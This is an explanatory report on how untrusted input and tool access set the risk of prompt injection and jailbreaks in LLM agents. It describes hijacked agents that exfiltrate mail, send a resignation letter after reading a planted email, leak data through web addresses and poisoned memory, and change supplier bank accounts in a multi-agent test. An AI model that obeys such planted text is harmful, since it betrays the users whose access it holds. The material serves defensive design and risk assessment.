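# Risk tiers for prompt injection and jailbreaks: how untrusted input and tool access set the danger of an LLM deployment

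## What prompt injection and jailbreaks are, and why tools raise the stakes

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation one token, or fragment of text, at a time. In most products, several people write parts of the prompt without dealing with one another. The operator, the organisation that deploys the model, supplies standing instructions called the system prompt. The user types a request, and the software then adds any documents, web pages or messages the request calls for.

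Prompt injection is an attack that steers a model with text from someone who has no right to direct it. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training or other safeguards should prevent. Both use ordinary language and don't require the attacker to break into anything. The damage depends mostly on what the operator has connected to the model.

### An email assistant reads a hostile message

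Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can search a mailbox and send mail. The model itself can only output text. To send a message, it outputs the name of a function, a recipient and the wording, and an ordinary program reads that output and runs the function. A function that the model can call in this way is a tool, and it may read data, change something, run code or send something out. A model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task is an agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that the term has no settled definition, but agents work in much the same way. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes a loop in which software prompts the model, acts on the output, and puts the result into the next prompt. Whatever a tool fetches therefore becomes part of the input to the model's next decision.

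Now a stranger sends one of the staff an email with hidden instructions telling the assistant to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the stranger. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, uses this case.) The next morning the user asks for a summary of unread mail. The assistant calls its search tool, the stranger's email comes back among the results, and its text enters the prompt alongside the user's request. If the model follows the hidden instructions, its next function call forwards the sensitive messages, even though the stranger never logged in and the user did nothing careless. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it.

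OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical version in which the stolen messages are tax documents, and another version that OpenAI produced in testing against an agent that operates the user's web browser. In the test, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

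### Who attacks, and who bears the harm

The hostile email is an indirect prompt injection because its instructions sit in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model overrides the operator's instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker is also normally the person typing, but they are trying to get around a restriction on what the model may do or produce.

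| Attack | Who attacks | Whose authority the attack abuses or defeats | Who usually bears the harm | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who can plant text where the model will read it | The user's, since the agent acts with the user's access | The user | A stranger's message gets private mail forwarded |
| Direct prompt injection | The person typing | The operator's, whose instructions lose their force | The operator, and people whose data the operator holds | An employee gets the assistant to search a mailbox that its instructions put off limits |
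| Jailbreak | The person typing | The developer's or operator's, whose safeguards fail | Often people outside the conversation | An employee gets it to write a fraudulent letter that it should refuse to write |

NIST sorts the attacks by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker has "query access", which means they can put questions to the model. An indirect attacker has "resource control", which means they can alter a document or web page that the model will take in. This is the more useful distinction for someone approving a deployment, because they can find out who can type to the system and who can write something it will read.

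Prompt injection and jailbreaks can overlap. NIST defines a jailbreak as something the system's primary user attempts, but it also notes that text planted in a document can use jailbreaking techniques to override the operator's instructions. For example, an outsider trying to reach the user's email may first need to defeat a safeguard.

Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people keep using his term when they mean jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Someone who coaxes a forbidden answer out of a model with no operator's instructions in the prompt is therefore jailbreaking it.

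Many sources don't apply this test. In NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, the example of direct prompt injection is a well-known family of prompts for getting past trained-in safety filters, which Willison would call jailbreaks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, uses an even broader definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP counts even a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore refer to outsiders stealing email or to users getting a model to write rude poems, and it is worth checking which before relying on it.

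### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. A visitor who types SQL instead may get the database to run it, and so read or alter every record.

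Programmers can fix this properly with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately, as a value. The database engine has already determined what the command is, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) against applying this experience to prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. An LLM has no such distinction. The system prompt, the request and the stranger's email form one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the right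 source, or mark which passages are data, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But because the model itself still lacks the distinction, he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has.

NIST likens the two flaws, but its disagreement with David C is smaller than it looks. Both sources attribute the problem to data and instructions sharing one channel. David C objects to the inference that a known flaw must have a known fix.

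Developers wrap each part of a prompt in markers that label it as the operator's, the user's or a tool's output, and they train models to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how these labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped each of several passages of ordinary web text in every label in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity which label a token had come under. Because the wording was identical each time, the probe could learn only the labels' effects.

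Then they gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output. If the labels had determined the probe's reading, it would have been close to 0% "user" and 100% "tool". In one model it was 88% "user" and 9% "tool". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probe found the least to 70% where it found the most.

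This is good evidence that the boundary is weak in the models Ye and colleagues examined, and it supplies a mechanism for what David C argues from first principles. It does not rule out that training could strengthen the boundary. Probes also need access to a model's internals, which outsiders rarely get for the leading commercial systems, so applying the result to those systems takes some extrapolation.

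### The confusable deputy and its tools

David C proposes a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The email assistant fits because it is allowed to read the whole mailbox, while the stranger is only allowed to send mail to it. If the stranger tricks the assistant into acting for him, he can use access that nobody gave him.

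Engineers can usually repair a classical confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. An LLM has no reliable way to make that check, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". An organisation that accepts this weakness will remain can't plan to deploy now and patch it later. It has to decide how much harm it could tolerate, and David C warns that an LLM may be the wrong thing to use if it could cause more harm than that.

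His rule for judging possible harm is to assume the worst that could follow from "giving an attacker direct access" to the tools. For the email assistant, that means imagining the stranger using the search and send functions himself. The designer only has to read down the list of tools, not predict what an attacker would write or how the model would respond. David C also passes on a corollary, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes that party's information. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have only the powers one would give a stranger, which would be safe but would rule out much of what people want an email assistant for.

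NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion from its own work on securing agents. An attack needs a way for the adversary's text to enter the system and something harmful downstream that the text can trigger. NVIDIA found that most of the risk comes from the tools, and that the main danger is misinformation when no tool can do anything sensitive. If the company removes the assistant's ability to send, the stranger's email can still distort the summary, perhaps by making a false invoice look legitimate, but a person would have to be fooled before any money moved.

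Direct attacks on agents with tools are more dangerous than NVIDIA suggests. It says that direct attacks typically affect only the attacker's own session and so have limited impact, which is true of a plain chatbot. But NIST points out that a user who manipulates an agent's tool calls may be able to compromise the systems behind it, for instance by having the operator's database run his queries. A customer-service agent with access to every customer's records exposes them all to any customer who uses it.

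The worst-case rule gives the maximum harm but not how often it occurs, and public evidence on frequency is thin. OWASP's list of August 2026 ranks prompt injection first for the third year running, yet OWASP acknowledges, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that a ranking by raw incident counts would leave it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that few clean cases reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier ways to make money or if victims had failed to notice attacks, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

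### Whether the remaining risk could be small enough

OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it does not conclude that agents must go without powerful tools. It wants people to trust a browser agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent. The model tests each attack in a simulator and revises it, a process that produced the resignation letter. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that work, and uses records of those attacks to improve the safeguards around the agent.

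If training and safeguards made successful attacks rare and difficult enough, companies might reasonably accept the remaining risk, as they do with email. Employees sometimes fall for fraudulent messages, but companies still let them use email. The analogy is limited because a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next, whereas NIST describes attacks typed to models that work across many different queries, and some that carry over to models other than the one they were developed on.

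Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained to resist planted instructions may do so because it recognises the text as a tool's output, or only because the request resembles attacks it saw in training. Only the first should protect against attacks nobody has tried yet. Whether training works therefore has to be judged by measured attack success rates, especially against adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to how the model and its defences behave.

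### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

This disagreement rests on a distinction between two kinds of defence. A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model outputs. If the company's mail server blocks the assistant from sending email to outside addresses, no wording in the stranger's email can change that. A probabilistic control, such as safety training, works only some of the time. Another example is a classifier, a second model that flags incoming text that looks like an attack.

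David C wants designers to put deterministic safeguards first. NIST suggests they assume that injection will be possible wherever a model processes untrusted input, which is any text, image or file that someone not authorized to direct the model could have written. Meta's Rule of Two, which limits the risky properties an unsupervised agent may combine, is based on the same assumption. The Frontier Model Forum would use both deterministic and non-deterministic safeguards, arguing that hard limits alone may make a system much less useful.

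A deterministic control stops only what its rule covers. The block on outside addresses would have stopped the tax documents from being sent, but not the resignation letter, because the chief executive is a colleague. Requiring the user to approve every outgoing message would cover both cases. Software can guarantee that the approval request appears, but not that the user reads it before clicking, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that some people will not.

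## Listing the untrusted inputs and the tools, and checking for dangerous combinations

To apply David C's worst-case rule, a designer needs a list of the routes by which an outsider's text can reach the model and a list of what the tools can do. A conventional software inventory is little help. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that it may show that an agent uses a browser library but not whether the agent can email outsiders without approval. The designer then traces which inputs can reach which tools and checks whether any combination gives an attacker everything they need.

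### Who can write to the agent

A reviewer should ask who could write to each channel that feeds the model, because often more people can write to a channel than usually do.

| Channel | Who can write there | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Everyone who can reach the prompt, which on a public service means anyone | An employee may be entitled to ask questions but not to override the operator's instructions |
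| Email and messages | Anyone who has the address | Attachments, and text formatted so that people don't see it |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post on it | Comments and forum posts on reputable sites |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the collection or upload to it | Customer records that a public web form fills in |
| Tool results | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool | Bug reports that strangers file on a company's own code |
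| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | The supplier may reword the description after the operator has approved the tool |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text an earlier session processed | The user may never have seen the note that the agent kept |
| Other agents | Anyone whose text those agents have read | A colleague's agent looks like an internal source |

Tool descriptions are probably the least obvious entry. Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which programs called MCP servers each offer one or more tools. Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language. The model reads it when deciding which tool to call, so the supplier's text can reach the model before anyone has used the tool. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) gives the example of a weather server installed alongside a banking server. The weather server can't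 query the bank, but its author can use it to instruct the model to do so. Dutta and Moharir therefore record where each tool came from, when someone last reviewed it, and a hash of its description, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the wording does.

### What each tool can read, change, run and send

The tool list needs four entries for each tool: what it can read, change, run and send. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, a method for working out how an attacker could harm a particular deployment, describe a set-up that shows why. A developer who runs a small online booking business uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to answer customers' email and work on the product's code. He gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In its default configuration, the assistant has roughly these powers:

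| Tool | Read | Change | Run | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Files, credentials and the customer database | The same | Any program on the machine | Data to any internet address |
| File tools | Source code, configuration, and a file of passwords and keys | The same | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Browser | Any web page | Whatever a site lets a visitor change | Scripts on the pages it opens | Form entries, and the addresses it requests |
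| Messages and email | Customers' support mail | Nothing | Nothing | Messages in the developer's name |
| Long-term memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Notes for later ones | Nothing | Nothing |

The assistant has no database tool, but it can reach the customer database by running shell commands. An inventory that listed only tool names would therefore omit the most valuable thing the assistant can access. The file tools are also more dangerous than they look, because they can open a file of passwords, and anyone who obtains those passwords can use everything they unlock.

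In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) calls such powers ambient authority, meaning the credentials, network access and privileges that a tool picks up from the machine it runs on, whether or not its job requires them. He gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran four scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the task needed only file reading and writing, but the agent used the shell in 40% of runs. In another, secrets were left in the machine's environment settings, and the agent accessed them in every run. Ten runs of a scenario designed to illustrate a risk can't give a rate for real deployments, but they do show that it is unwise to assume an agent won't use access its task doesn't require.

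Two of Goel's other cases affect what the inventory should record. A coding agent may run in a restricted container but be able to trigger the company's automated build system, which holds production credentials, so the "run" column should include anything a tool can trigger elsewhere. An assistant that uses company-wide credentials may fetch documents for an employee who has no right to open them, so the inventory should record whose permissions each tool uses.

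In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos recommends that security teams make this list in their first week and include every credential a tool can reach, the current sandbox settings and the network connections the agent is expected to need. Keeping the list current is harder. Dutta and Moharir wrote structured records for 13 open-source agents, then inserted 33 changes, such as new tools, wider permissions and missing approval steps. Their software identified the type of every change, but the test was fairly easy because the changes were already in the records. The software couldn't have detected a tool that someone connected without updating the record, which is a good reason to generate the record from the live configuration.

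Suppliers could do some of the labelling. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, describes the labels that MCP servers can already attach to a tool, including whether it only reads, can destroy data or reaches outside its local environment. Several pending proposals, it reports, would add labels for private data, untrusted content and the ability to send data out, so that an application could detect a dangerous combination automatically. But suppliers write these labels themselves, so a read-only label might justify skipping a confirmation if the operator trusts the server, while the same label from an unknown server is untrusted text.

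### Tracing paths from an input to a tool

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from older security work for what an attack needs: a source, which is the attacker's way in, and a sink, which is the capability the attacker misuses. For each untrusted input, the designer can ask which sensitive tools the model could call after reading it.

An analyst can also start from the harm and work backwards, as Van hamme and colleagues do. One harm they consider for the booking business is a malicious customer obtaining other customers' records. To do this, he must redirect the agent and get the records out. He can attempt the first by writing to the support address, as any customer might. They list the routes to each goal and rate each route's likelihood as low, moderate or high.

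They then combine the ratings. An attacker will choose the easiest route to a goal, so the goal is as likely as its most likely route. The attacker must achieve both goals, so the likelihood of the whole attack is that of the less likely goal, or $\min_i \max_j L_{ij}$, where $L_{ij}$ is the likelihood of route $j$ to goal $i$. Blocking one route doesn't lower this likelihood if an equally easy route to the same goal remains.

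That is what happened in the booking case. With the default settings, the risk was 9, the top of their scale. They then considered running the shell in a container without network access. This stopped shell commands from sending data out, but the messaging tool runs outside the container, so the agent could still email the records to the attacker. The Telegram app would also automatically fetch an image whose web address contained the records. The risk stayed at 9, and fell to 3 only once the operator had also restricted who could receive email and removed data-carrying web addresses from the agent's replies. The likelihood of an attacker redirecting the agent stayed high throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' email.

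The scores depend on expert judgement, and a different analyst might have given a 6 instead of a 9. But the two overlooked exits result from how the software is built, so tracing the paths would reveal them regardless of the scores.

Tracing untrusted inputs to tools is simplest when software calls the model and tools in a fixed order, because a diagram can show every path. An agent that chooses its own next step can loop back to any tool, and NVIDIA considers listing all its possible paths in advance generally impractical. For such an agent, it is safest to assume that every untrusted input can reach every tool.

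### How taint spreads

Security engineers call text tainted if it came from an untrusted source or if such a source could have influenced it. NVIDIA applies this strictly, treating every model output and tool action that depends on untrusted data as untrusted too. Suppose the email assistant reads a stranger's message and saves a summary to a shared folder. The summary is tainted, and so is the briefing that another agent prepares from the folder a week later.

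This rule is pessimistic, since most summaries of a stranger's mail will be accurate, but nobody can reliably tell afterwards which words the stranger influenced. The inventory only has to mark where taint can go. The section on limiting a hijacked agent covers software that tracks taint and restricts the agent accordingly.

Memory can carry untrusted input the furthest. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, quotes a Google paper's warning about an agent that reads a malicious document and stores part of it as a "fact". The stored text could then influence later, unrelated conversations. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor that loads in every session, and wants security teams to log each memory write as a security event.

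McKerchar distinguishes injections by how far they travel. The mildest disappears when the session ends. One that the agent writes to memory returns each time the memory loads. An injection may also pass to another agent that reads the first agent's output, or enter a shared database and reach any agent that uses it, perhaps in a different organisation. McKerchar admits that the boundaries are soft, and that an attacker has less reliable control the further the text travels. The boundaries are still useful places to look because someone could inspect the text at each hop.

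Ordinary files can also act as memory. Goel gives the example of a configuration file that an agent alters in one task and that affects production systems long after the task ends. If an agent can write to a file that it or another agent will later read, that file belongs on both the list of inputs and the list of things a tool can change.

### The lethal trifecta

Tracing every path takes time, and most people connecting an agent to their email won't do it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered a much quicker check for one kind of harm, the theft of data. An agent is open to such theft if it combines three things:

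- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

The email assistant in the previous section has all three, and so does the booking assistant, several times over. OpenAI's experience suggests checking for data theft first, since most of the attacks it sees developed against ChatGPT try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to a third party.

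Willison is particularly worried about people who mix tools from different suppliers. A vendor whose product contains all three ingredients can usually block the route by which data leaves once someone reports an attack. Nobody can do that for a user who has combined one company's mailbox tool with another's web browser. A single tool can also contain all three ingredients. Willison's example is an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public bug reports, open private code and publish changes.

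*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. It found 1,062 tools (8.7%) that an attacker could use for at least one step in a chain that takes in hostile text, collects private data and discloses it. Those tools were on 370 servers, 27.2% of the total. The 2025 figures don't show how many people had installed a complete chain. But since more than a quarter of the servers had at least one such tool, a person who installs several servers could easily assemble a chain without meaning to.

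An organisation can turn the check into a rule about permissions. The example policy in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) forbids any agent from being able both to read the database and to either email outsiders or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the software removes the permission to send data out. This rule is stricter than the trifecta because it applies even to an agent that reads nothing untrusted. That may be worthwhile, since it is hard to be sure that an agent has no untrusted input.

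### Exits that look like reading

Of the three ingredients, external communication is the easiest to overlook, because an agent communicates whenever it opens a web page, not only when it sends email or uploads files. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser fetching a page sends the site the page's full address, which sites commonly record in their logs. If an attacker gets the agent to request an address on his own site with private data written into it, he can read the data in his log. The request may happen in the background, when software loads an image or previews a link, and the agent's visible answer may contain nothing suspicious.

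An inventory that lists web browsing as a "read" tool is therefore wrong. A chat window that automatically displays images can also send data out, but it may not appear on the tool list because the model doesn't call it. Willison also counts links that the agent offers for the user to click, and the Google paper he quotes adds commit messages.

Before an agent loads a web address, OpenAI checks whether that exact address already appears in an index of public web pages, compiled without access to any user's conversations. If it doesn't, the agent must try another site or the user must approve the request. An address that existed before the conversation is much less likely to contain something from it. OpenAI found that limiting the agent to well-known sites was insufficient because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted address may end at the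 attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

The check covers only data leaked through the address itself. OpenAI says the check doesn't establish that the page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. An agent with this protection still takes in untrusted input, and it may have other ways to send data out.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Stolen data is only part of what an attacker might want. The resignation letter in OpenAI's test disclosed no secrets, and the trifecta wouldn't have flagged an agent that could delete files but not send them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to cover such harms. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

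- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start afresh partway through, Meta would not let it act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the operator must have another reliable way to check them.

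Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant and three other hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Properties kept | How Meta limits the third |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant, BC version | B and C | It processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends |
| Email assistant, AC version | A and C | It has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment |
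| Email assistant, AB version | A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |
| Travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Browsing researcher | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without stored session data, and the agent gets little private information beyond the first request |
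| Internal coder | B and C | A filter admits data according to who wrote it, and people review items that it wrongly blocks |

An agent classed without C may lack that capability entirely, or it may have it but need a person's approval to use it. Meta classes the travel assistant as AB because the user confirms each booking and deposit, even though both are changes of state. The two cases offer very different levels of protection, since the second relies on a person paying attention.

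Each version of the email assistant has a drawback. The AC version is safe because it has no real mailbox, but that makes it a test system rather than a product. The BC version can't summarise mail from strangers, which is much of what people want summarised. Its safety also depends on the security of trusted senders' accounts, since an attacker who takes over a friend's mailbox can send it text from an approved address. The AB version keeps the most useful functions, but unless a person checks each draft, it could still send something like the resignation letter to a trusted recipient.

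The risk in the other designs depends on how thoroughly the operator removes the third property. The travel assistant may open addresses returned by a search but not ones it composed itself, which blocks the address-based leak that OpenAI describes. The browsing researcher can submit forms anywhere on the web, so it can leak anything private in the user's first request. Meta would limit that information and tell the user how the agent might share it. The coder depends on knowing who wrote every piece of text it processes, which may be feasible for a company's own code but is harder for a bug report that an employee has copied from a customer.

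### Changing properties during a session

An agent can change which properties it has as it runs. Meta allows it to start as AC, gather material from the internet, and then switch irreversibly to B, losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The designer's task is to stop an attack from going from A through B to C.

The order matters because text the agent reads stays in its prompt. After the switch, what it read online can still influence it, so it must not regain C while that text remains. The opposite order would be unsafe because an agent that has read private files still has their contents in its prompt when it opens a hostile web page, and it can leak them even if it has lost access to the files. Meta mentions only disabling communication, but its definition of C also includes changing state, so after the switch the agent should not be able to alter internal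 records unsupervised either.

A new session with an empty prompt removes the taint, unless the agent has a memory. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on the rule, mbgsec asks whether property C includes changes to the agent's own stored state. mbgsec guesses that Meta meant only actions on the outside world, but considers stored state crucial for agents that keep notes between sessions. That seems right, because an agent that reads a web page on Monday and saves a note about it starts Tuesday's session with untrusted input, even if its prompt is empty. An operator who relies on fresh sessions should either clear the memory or count the agent as having property A from the start.

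### Willison's objection

In *New prompt injection papers*, a post of 2 November 2025, Willison called the rule a neat solution to the trifecta's main weakness, which is that it covers only data theft. He later added an objection. Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", but an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data or systems (B). He saw no easy fix, because an exception for one pair would spoil the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

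Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security. He had in mind an agent in a tight sandbox or cut off from production. Meta also changed the label on all three pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but if B includes every system where a bad change would matter, an AC agent is harmless almost by definition. The difficult question then becomes which systems are sensitive. An agent that reads strangers' comments and can post replies from a company's public social media account could do the company considerable damage, yet the company might not think of the account as sensitive because everything on it is public. Someone using the rule should consider the worst change an attacker could make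 through each entry in the "change" column of the tool list. If it would be serious, the system counts as B, even if its contents are public.

The other pairs leave risks too. An AB agent can't act, but it can mislead the person who reads its answer. A BC agent can make mistakes even without an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who asks his assistant to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The assistant writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so it cancels every booking of that age, and the payment software starts refunding customers whose bookings were valid. This requires only a plausible error and an agent with write access to the database.

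Meta acknowledges most of this. It says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes, spam, excessive privileges, agents helping attackers, or less serious results of prompt injection such as a false answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving a program only the access its job requires. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that run in the background, where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose.

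McKerchar complains that the rule fits badly with the uses people want. They want an agent to read their data, understand what is happening outside and act on it, which requires all three properties. He has seen pilot projects fail because their designers restricted the agent until it was useless. Few such projects will pass the rule outright, so it is best used to identify which agents need supervision and further controls.

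### Teams of agents that pass only one at a time

Dividing the work among several agents seems to avoid the problem, since one agent can read the mail and another can make the payments without either having all three properties. Alhindi tested this idea in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) on a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Only the email agent can read the suppliers' mail. It passes invoices to a second agent, which checks them against the firm's records. The others approve payments, make them, and coordinate the work.

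Each of the five agents follows the Rule of Two on its own. But the agents send text to one another, and some read a shared ledger where the invoice agent writes notes. Alhindi drew a graph with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first could pass text to the second, directly or through a shared tool. The agents that untrusted text can reach, $R(A)$, are found by following the arrows from the email agent. Doing the same for private data gives $R(B)$. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both sets, $R(A) \cap R(B)$, has property C, and four of the five agents met that condition.

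Alhindi then tested whether an attack would follow those arrows. He sent the team an email with a supplier's genuine invoice and a request to change the supplier's bank details. The email came from the supplier's usual address, as though an attacker had taken over the mailbox. In 23 of 40 runs, the hostile text reached the coordinator, two agents away from the inbox. In 7 runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one run it also replaced two other suppliers' accounts. No money went to the attacker during the test because the team had approved each invoice with the old details on file, but the next payment to a supplier would have gone to the account now on the list.

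These percentages apply to one email and one team running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A newer model might obey the hostile text less often. But the graph doesn't depend on the model, and it would have flagged the coordinator before anyone ran the system.

Alhindi fixed this by replacing the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each invoice. In another 40 runs, none of the hostile text reached any agent and no account changed. On a strict view, these four fields are still tainted because they come from the sender, so the fix works only if the program rejects anything long or free-form enough to contain an instruction. The fix also suits invoices better than most correspondence, since a team that has to summarise a customer's complaint, for example, needs the customer's own words. In that case, Alhindi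 would remove private data or the power to act from the agents those words can reach, or cut the links that carry them.

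## Assigning a risk tier

Alhindi's remedies all limit what a team of agents can do, and few organisations will want to apply them to everything they run. A risk tier helps them decide where such limits are worthwhile. The reviewer places each deployment on a short scale, so that an agent that pays invoices gets more scrutiny than a chatbot answering from help pages.

There seems to be no common standard for assigning risk tiers to LLM deployments. The US standards agency, NIST, is still settling the vocabulary. It released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agent systems on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), offers a common language as a basis for later standards, but it classifies attacks, not deployments. The law firm Pillsbury thinks NIST's separate initiative on agent standards may lead to guidance that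 influences buyers and regulators.

Companies and researchers have published their own scales, which grade different things. NVIDIA grades how predictably data flows through a system. Amazon Web Services' *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* grades what an agent may do and how independently it acts. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores twelve features of an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) grades the consequences of failure.

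| Scale | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, levels 0 to 3 | One request leads to one call to one model | The model decides freely which tools to call and when to stop |
| AWS, scopes 1 to 4 | A person starts the task, and the agent can only read | The agent starts its own tasks and acts without approval |
| ARC, from Liu and colleagues, tiers 1 to 3 | Every feature scores low | Any feature scores high |
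| Syed and colleagues, low to critical | Someone can easily verify the output | A failure does irreversible harm |

### Predictability and permission

At NVIDIA's level 1, software makes several calls to models in a fixed order. At level 2, the model chooses between branches at set points, and the possible paths are still few enough to list. At level 3, the model chooses each step freely, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that chooses one of five tools at each of ten steps could follow almost ten million different sequences.

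The level therefore measures how hard it is to find out whether untrusted text can reach a sensitive tool. NVIDIA deliberately treats how much harm the tool could do as a separate question. A sensitive tool in a level 1 system may be fairly safe if the designer has kept untrusted input away from it. A level 3 agent may also be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and the operator validates its output before using it.

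AWS distinguishes agency, the range of actions an agent has permission to take, from autonomy, how far it can act without human involvement. It illustrates its four scopes with a calendar assistant. In scope 1, the assistant finds times when two colleagues are free, and the user books the meeting. In scope 2, it sends the invitation once the user agrees. In scope 3, it picks a time and books it without asking. In scope 4, it reads an automatic summary of a video call, learns that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a slot without anyone requesting it. Anyone who spoke on the call could influence what the assistant does.

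The boundary between scopes 2 and 3 probably matters most to a reviewer. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI for public sector* gives a simple test for it. If the system can change anything without a person approving that specific change, it belongs in scope 3 or higher. An engineer can check this in the configuration without judging how independent the agent seems.

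### Whether more autonomy means more risk

NVIDIA says a higher autonomy level does not in itself mean higher risk. AWS's scale raises agency and autonomy together, from none of either at scope 1 to both in full at scope 4. AWS acknowledges that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, but its scale has no obvious place for such an agent.

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Huang (2025) objects that AWS merges the question of whether an agent can only read or can also write with the question of how independently it works. One of his examples is an agent that watches a company's payments for fraud. It starts its own investigations and searches without approval, which sounds like scope 4, but it can only flag transactions for a person to review, which sounds like scope 1. Huang worries that such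 an agent could leak customer data in bulk. He also dislikes AWS's name for scope 1, "no agency", because even a read-only agent decides what to look up and how to combine what it finds.

Huang would grade the two questions separately. Reading scores 1, writing 2, and doing both 3. Low, medium and high independence also score 1, 2 and 3, and the risk score is the product. The fraud agent gets $1 \times 3 = 3$, while an agent that can write but needs approval for every change gets $2 \times 1 = 2$. Yet Huang argues that the fraud agent is the safer of the two, so his scores contradict his own judgement. The numbers are only ranks, and there is no reason to think that high independence is exactly three times as risky as low. Separating the questions is still useful without the arithmetic. (Anyone comparing the two schemes should note that Huang calls independence "agency", while AWS calls it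 "autonomy".)

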